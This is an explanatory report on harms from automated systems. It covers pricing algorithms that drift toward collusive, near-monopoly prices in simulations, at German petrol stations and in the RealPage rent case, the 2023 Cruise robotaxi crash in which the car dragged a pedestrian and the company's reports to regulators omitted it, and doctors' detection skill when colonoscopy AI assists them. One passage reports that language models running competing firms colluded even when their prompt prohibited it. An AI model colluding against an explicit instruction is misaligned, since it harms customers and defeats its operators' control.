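Most of the early experiments used Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Q-learning programs that keep trying enough random prices do not collude at all. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a comparison in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged reached near-monopoly prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned ended up competing.

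These are serious objections to any claim that pricing software always colludes, but they offer weaker reassurance, because other, simpler methods also lead to high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for systems that estimate how buyers respond to price and then choose the most profitable price, with no punishment involved. The estimate can be wrong if it leaves out competitors' prices. Suppose two stations happen to raise their prices on the same days. Neither loses many customers, because drivers have nowhere cheaper to go. A program that uses only its own station's data will estimate that drivers barely respond to price, and will recommend charging more.

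Well-designed programs can also keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) is part of a line of theory on how they can do this without threatening each other. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) summarises one result, in which prices end up close to the monopoly level when one firm uses a "no-regret" program and the other maximises its own revenue. A no-regret program does about as well over time as the best single price it could have chosen in hindsight.

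Calvano and colleagues would not call these outcomes collusion, because they use the word only when there is a scheme of reward and punishment. Other economists use it for any high price that algorithms produce. Customers pay the same under either definition, but the choice of definition matters a great deal to anyone writing a rule against collusion.

### Margins at German petrol stations

A simulated market leaves out a lot, such as lasting changes in costs or demand that affect only one firm. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, changed.

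No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

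A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. To allow for this, the researchers looked at encouragement from the brand's head office, which does not depend on conditions at any single station. As a proxy for that encouragement, they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, or 1.5 cents a litre for a station that earns 10 cents a litre.

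The increase appeared only where stations had competitors nearby. If the software had just been better at judging demand, stations with no local rival should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted the software, and they were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives this figure as 30 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) and other works still quote a 2020 draft's figures of 9 per cent for stations with competitors and 28 per cent for two-station markets.

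Stations in markets where everyone had adopted the software also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, though it could also be ordinary price matching. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that nobody knows how widely competing stations used the same software. If they did, a shared supplier might explain the result better than independent learning. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company. The study provides strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that programs learned to collude by themselves.

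The stations wanted more profit and got it, so the software did not backfire on them. Higher prices for drivers were a side effect. Germany's price transparency system is a better example of a backfire. Stations must report their prices to a public database, which helps drivers find the cheapest petrol but also allows stations to track every rival's prices with software. Drivers would have struggled to notice a rise of a few cents or know its cause. The researchers found it only because the same database gave them the prices, and their first results came out three years after the software spread.

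### Why the law may not apply

Competition law in the United States and the European Union mostly punishes agreements. Two rivals who fix prices over the telephone break the law, but two who arrive at the same high price by watching each other generally do not. *Learning to Charge More* explains that independent programs can therefore generally keep prices high legally, provided they never communicate. The responsibility gap here is a legal one, because each firm lawfully chose to buy software and none made an agreement with its rivals.

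Lawmakers had reasons to leave this gap open. People seldom manage to coordinate prices without talking, and a court cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore its competitors' prices. Calvano and colleagues think pricing programs weaken the first reason. They also say an authority can demand a copy of a program and test it in a simulated market, which it could never do with a human manager. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that the law target the pricing strategy itself, so that a program built to punish competitors' price cuts would be illegal whatever price it charged. But a test for punishment would miss programs that reach high prices without it.

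A stricter proposal would ban pricing programs from responding to rivals' prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) attributes the idea to the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who had found that competing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) examines that harm from a legal angle. Enforcing the ban would be easier than searching for collusive strategies. However, the ban would also stop a shop from automatically matching a competitor's discount, and it would not help with programs that overcharge because they ignore the competition.

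Telling the software not to collude does not seem to be enough either. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language models ran competing firms. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

### RealPage and rivals' data

The best-known American case is closer to an ordinary cartel. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software drew on private data from competing landlords, and by June 2023 tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease details knowing that the company would use them to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage denied breaking the law.

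Lawyers call such an arrangement "hub and spoke". The competitors (the spokes) don't deal with each other directly, but each has a contract with the same company (the hub), which collects their information and guides their prices. A court can look for an agreement in those contracts and in what the landlords knew about each other's participation. The programs in Calvano's experiment had no hub, and each received only prices that any customer could see.

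RealPage and the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Separately, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

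In 2025, several states passed laws restricting pricing software. New York's took effect that December and bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices. Connecticut has restricted rent-setting software since January 2026. California's law took effect the same month and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. Businesses may not use such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressure others into adopting its recommended prices.

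All of these measures target shared software or shared data. They would not cover two petrol stations whose separate programs read prices from a public database. Even if both stations had bought the same program, a claimant under California's law would have to prove an agreement or coercion.

### Can rules for single products catch this?

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended use and places the heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk, which do not include ordinary retail pricing. Some critics think cases like this one reveal a basic mistake in AI regulation. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such rules treat risk as a property of one system, when harm often comes from how systems, firms and users affect each other. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* makes a related criticism of the Act's definition of systemic risk,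 which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society. In a complex system, where many parts interact, the overall result can be hard to foresee even for someone who understands every part.

The pricing evidence supports much of this. In small German markets, the software raised a fuel station's margins only if its competitors had also adopted it, so an inspector could not have told from one station's program whether drivers would pay more. In Lee's mixed markets, the results for each model alone were also a poor guide to what happened when different models were in the same market.

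Paz goes further and argues that better risk assessment cannot solve the problem because it assumes simple causes and effects. The pricing experiments suggest otherwise. Calvano and colleagues repeatedly got high prices across a wide range of settings, so the outcome was quite predictable once somebody tested the programs together. A regulator could require suppliers to test their software against copies of itself and against leading rival products before selling it. That would still be a rule about a single product, and it would use the kind of simulation that Paz recommends. The comparison between learning methods showed that the design of the individual program also matters.

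Product-based regulation is also only part of the reason the law misses this harm. Competition law has always dealt with relations between firms, but it misses the harm because it looks for an agreement. A regulator that focused only on interaction would still have to decide what to prohibit.

Paz's warning that people adapt to new rules, sometimes in ways that defeat them, is better supported. Germany changed its rules on petrol pricing on 1 April 2026. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) found that margins on petrol then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. The effect faded over time, and the study covered only a few weeks, so it cannot show whether the reform will cost drivers money in the long run.

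*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues for acting before the evidence is complete when harms spread quickly. That argument is weaker for petrol prices, because higher margins cost drivers a few cents a litre and the harm builds up gradually, which leaves time to gather evidence before choosing a remedy. Clark and Ershov suggest starting with a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would show whether competing stations share a supplier, and so whether the German case looks more like RealPage or Calvano's experiment.

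## A robotaxi's safety manoeuvre and the report that left it out

People notice a car crash at once, while the harm from pricing software adds up a few cents at a time and can go unmeasured for years. In October 2023, a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. It hit her, stopped, and then drove off again with her underneath, carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make crashes safer. Officials from several agencies met the operator the next day, but they left without knowing that the car had moved again after it stopped.

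The operator was Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). Much of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and disagreed with some of their conclusions.

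### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

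Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. The Cruise car braked too late to lose much speed and hit her at 18.6 mph.

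| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops for about a twentieth of a second, then moves off |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already pulling over |
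| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Analysts disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. At 18.4 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 40 feet before braking, and she was only 21.5 feet away. A computer can react faster, but the car sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered its lane. Koopman points out that, on Exponent's own figures, the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered.

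He also faults how the car drove before the Nissan hit her. While she was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Why the car drove off again

After a collision, Cruise's cars could make an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", in which it moved to the edge of the road. The outermost lane stop was for less severe collisions. The software chose between them partly based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred.

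The software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman did not affect its response at this stage. The response depended on the location of the impact, which the software inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. By then she was on the ground, so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and chose the milder response.

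Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Engineers call the goal a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Cruise's cars had often stalled in San Francisco's streets and got in the way of emergency crews, so the company had a particular reason to avoid blocking lanes. But pulling over relies on an unstated assumption that the car can move without hurting anyone. That assumption holds after almost every minor collision, but it failed on Fifth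 Street because a person was under the car.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Koopman replies that anyone running driverless robotaxis must expect severe, messy situations that the designers thought unforeseeable. A car that wrongly moves can maim someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while by wrongly staying put. Remote staff connected within five seconds, so Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for their advice after any collision, even if this blocks more traffic. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

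Cruise's engineers and safety staff quickly saw the danger, and on the afternoon of 3 October they asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had fixed the flaw. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record. Cruise's driverless cars continued to carry passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks.

### What Cruise told the authorities

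A Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 am. More than 100 employees knew before the first meeting with officials later that morning. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video from the car's cameras, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. The engineer who played it was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing.

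Cruise dealt with several regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to drive without a human at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry paying passengers. The accounts below come from Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed Cruise's staff but not the officials.

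| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out; nobody mentioned the dragging | Full video that afternoon, written report on 3 November |
| DMV | The full video, with glitches, according to most Cruise staff; a video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | Full video on 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Full video on 19 October, with written answers that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
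| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | In the same meeting, once officials asked |
| The press | A video that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had come to a complete stop | Blog post on 24 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, someone said that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst thing to do, and nobody from Cruise added that the car had done so. Recollections differ on who said this first.

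The omission from the written reports is harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain it. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to senior colleagues, including the deputy general counsel. Cruise submitted it on 3 October with no mention of the dragging. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there was nothing to update. Only the third report included the dragging, after GM had pressed Cruise to add it.

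Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a preoccupation with press stories that left out the Nissan, and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video that same day. This argument is reasonable, but one employee reportedly said "we dodged a bullet", and some staff were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

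The firm was also not neutral. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that its clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a much harsher description of its conduct. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco, describes a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise made the admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, so it does not establish what each employee intended, but it gives reason to doubt the law firm's conclusion.

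The programmer Dan Luu thinks the behaviour the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. If he is right, replacing the managers at one company will do little to fix the problem, because people who move from ordinary software to dangerous machines will bring the same habits.

### Permits, penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

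On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said that the car's behaviour after the collision was dangerous and that Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour had hindered the department's work. The DMV had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver in the car, but within days it stopped driverless operations across the United States.

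GM then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Vogt resigned, and ten other people involved in the briefings left.

The fines were small by comparison. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). The California utilities commission collected $112,500. The criminal case added $500,000 that November under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge and drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

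In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason. But Cruise had not returned to driverless service in the 14 months since the suspension, while its main rival, Waymo, had expanded. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down, which would mean that the effort to protect the company's reputation also backfired.

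### How the American system finds and fixes faults

No federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. For automated cars, its main source of information is the crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 order (current version: *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025).

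A company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended, and if one of the following happened:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user;
- an airbag went off;
- a vehicle had to be towed away, if the automated car needs no human driver.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the deadlines. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. They now have five days to report and no longer have to send the ten-day update, though they must send any important new information by the middle of the following month (Mayer Brown, 2025). They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported. In practice, a new $1,000 threshold for property damage narrows the order, which used to cover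 any damage by a driverless car, although FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) describes it as a new reporting duty. Smaller damage now counts only if the car was alone in the crash or struck something itself.

The longer deadline would have made little difference to Cruise, whose leaders knew about the dragging within hours and still left it out of a report a week later. Losing the ten-day report matters more, because having to file a second report by a set date gives a company a reason to recheck its first. The order also leaves room for evasion because a company writes its own account of the crash and can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. The maximum penalty for false or late reports is about $139 million for a related series of violations, roughly 90 times what Cruise paid. The order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

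If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, move to a deeper engineering analysis, and then demand a recall. It opened an evaluation of Cruise on 16 October 2023, citing four incidents in which the company's cars might not have taken enough care around pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of the incidents, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

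In most robotaxi recalls, the company files a description of the defect with NHTSA and changes the software, without taking any cars to a workshop. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, and its update would have kept the car still after the October collision. Because one company controls the whole fleet, a fix can reach every car within days, whereas the owners of ordinary cars may ignore a recall notice for years. But neither a software recall nor an investigation by itself takes cars off the road. State regulators stopped Cruise through its permit, and not every state required one.

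### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has become the main test of this system. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles because its software could fail to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating minor collisions of this kind for a year. Waymo had already updated the software months earlier, so the recall put the defect and its remedy on public record but did not change how any car drove.

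The school bus case was more serious. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said its car had approached from an angle that hid the lights and the sign. In October NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles.

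Waymo's cars also passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. Cameras on the buses had recorded 19 violations by late November, some of them after Waymo had told the school district that it was updating its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and the district could not compel it. At the time, Texas required no special permit for driverless cars and barred cities from regulating them.

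Waymo had installed an update on 3,067 vehicles by mid-November 2025 and recalled them in December. Its cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry. A recall notice records that a company has applied a remedy, but someone still has to check that the remedy works. In Austin, the school district did this with cameras it had installed to catch human drivers.

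None of these passes had to appear in a crash report, because no car hit anyone and the federal order does not cover near misses. NHTSA can investigate them, but it has to learn of them from another source.

That same month, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, which opened another investigation. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said the car stayed still until the child had got up and walked to the pavement, and only then moved to the side of the road, the same manoeuvre that had injured the woman in San Francisco.

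### Where regulators still rely on the company

Several things helped people find out what Cruise's car had done. A badly injured woman lay in a city street, and a bystander called the emergency services within two minutes, though Koopman found no sign that Cruise ever did. The video included nine of the car's camera views. Several agencies had a reason to ask about the crash, so an omission in one meeting could come out in another. City officials saw a clean copy of the video and asked about what it showed. Three days later, *Forbes* published the story after a local politician told its reporter about the dragging. The DMV could also act without first winning a court case. Parents in the Dutch benefits affair had none of these advantages, and neither do drivers who overpay for petrol.

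But Cruise held almost all the technical evidence, including the recordings, the sensor data and the remote operators' accounts, and it decided which clip to play. When the DMV asked on 10 October for footage from all nine cameras, from a minute before the impact until the police had the car disabled, Cruise first showed a different version without the clearest angles. The public is in a similar position with Waymo's crash in Santa Monica, because the reassuring speed figures came from Waymo.

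Regulators could reduce this reliance by making companies submit the complete recording with every injury report, on a deadline too short for anyone to edit it. They would still need staff who can interpret the data. Video also shows only part of why a car moved, and it would not have revealed the mislabelled map. The rule would not help with near misses that go unreported. To detect those, regulators need records that the company does not control, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

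## Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them find polyps?

It is not yet clear whether working with AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps on their own. A Polish study found signs of such a decline in 2025, but studies in Japan and Norway did not. Doctors and patients would probably not notice a decline, because nothing records a polyp that a doctor fails to see. The patient goes home reassured, and any cancer that grows from the polyp may take years to appear.

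### How the software marks a polyp

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The doctor usually removes any polyps during the same procedure. Many are harmless, but those called adenomas can turn into cancer over several years, so removing them prevents some cancers.

Hospitals judge endoscopists, the doctors who do this work, largely by their adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. But the rate is only a proxy for good care, because finding one tiny adenoma counts as much as finding five large ones.

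Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then looks more closely and decides what to do. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor exposes it. False alarms are common. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most lasting only a moment.

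### Detection with the AI on

In most trials, doctors detect more polyps with the software on. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, reports the pooled result of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* puts the relative improvement at 26 per cent for the Olympus system that the Polish doctors used.

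Experienced doctors may gain less from AI help. Heise's *Colonoscopy study* reports that a randomised trial in German private practices found no measurable benefit for them. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found no clear increase in the detection rate at Taiwanese centres where it was already high.

The largest study of everyday practice is more favourable. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gave the software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved about as much as the rest.

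It is less certain whether this prevents cancer, because many of the extra adenomas are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers, and that doctors using AI also remove 11 to 39 per cent more harmless polyps. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network compared periods before and after AI was introduced, and found about half as many cancers in the three years after a colonoscopy in the later period. However, other things may also have improved between the two periods.

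### What happened in Poland when the AI was off

In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres (in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski) began using the Olympus software as part of a trial. It switched on and off automatically, on a random schedule of days, so the same doctors regularly worked with and without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, so that doctors had time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

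| | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) | 284 |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) | 224 |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) | 253 |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before, a drop of about a fifth. Given the sample size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105 per 1,000. It seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 62 or 63 per 1,000 examinations, although the study was too small to rule out a change.

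Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived. Across all the later examinations, with and without AI, the rate was 240 per 1,000, down from 284. If the software caused that whole decline, it backfired, because the centres had adopted it to find more adenomas. The VA's experience suggests that this is not the usual result. At its facilities with AI, detection rose across all colonoscopies combined, counting those where the doctor left the AI off.

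### Was the AI responsible?

Other things changed in Poland at the same time. The national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the relevant examinations in the three months after the software arrived, up from 795 in the three months before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

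*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the season or a longer trend could explain the fall, since the study had no comparison centres without AI. Chance may also have exaggerated it. The largest drop, 12 percentage points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate, and rates tend to fall back after an unusually good three months.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They reply that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But it would be equally surprising if three months of part-time AI use eroded skills built up over decades.

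A lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill. Doctors who get used to prompts may search less actively even when the AI is off. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when the AI was on. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the Polish research, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. If he is right, the usual term, "deskilling", may be misleading, because attention can recover much faster than a lost skill.

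The study prompted several letters to the journal, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In reply to the letters, the researchers who ran the study called their work "hypothesis-generating", which is about as much as the evidence supports, and asked for proper trials.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

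In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
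|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not gain from the AI or clearly lose anything afterwards, though the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors found more with AI on. Their figure for the last phase is hard to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and all seven had gained experience by then.

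Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. People may relax more when they expect to have the help again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison with Poland, because its doctors kept using AI in half of the examination rooms and worked without it in the others. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found that detection rates did not decline in the rooms without AI, and that doctors who started with high rates improved there. But the experience doctors gained over those three years could hide a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an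 otherwise favourable editorial, also points out that the research team included developers of the software.

The Japanese study also found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI but only 16 in the equally large group with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the AI's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so finding them would hardly depend on AI. They think the patients in the two groups probably differed. This is plausible, but such a difference would also make the study's other comparisons between the groups less reliable.

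### When unaided skill still matters

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, better technology has made opening the abdomen largely unnecessary. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may make good use of the attention AI saves them, for instance by exposing more of the bowel lining. In their view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

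Colonoscopy has not reached the point Chehade describes. Some clinics have no AI, and the software cannot find polyps that the camera never shows. It also seems to help less with sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancerous and are easy to overlook. In the VA study, detection of these lesions did not improve after statistical adjustment, and they were not counted in the Polish study.

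Trainees may be more at risk than the experienced doctors in the Polish study, because they could fail to learn the skill in the first place. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors used the AI mainly as a backup, and most late-career doctors stopped using it because they found it distracting. A sample of 13 is too small to show whether this pattern holds more widely.

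Some evidence comes from other occupations. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. This result shows a failure to learn something new. A clearer example of losing an old skill is a group of accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when their firm gave up an automated system after more than a decade.

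### Why approval would miss a loss of skill

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first polyp-detection software, GI Genius, in 2021. In the main trial, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1 per cent of patients when they used the software and 42.0 per cent when they did not. Trials like this use unaided examinations only as a benchmark for the device, so they do not test whether the doctors' own performance has changed since they began using AI.

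A decline in doctors' skill could make the software look better. In Poland, someone who saw only the later months would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but the rate before AI was introduced was 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may come from weaker performance in the comparison group. The VA study is less vulnerable to this problem because its comparison facilities did not use the software during the study.

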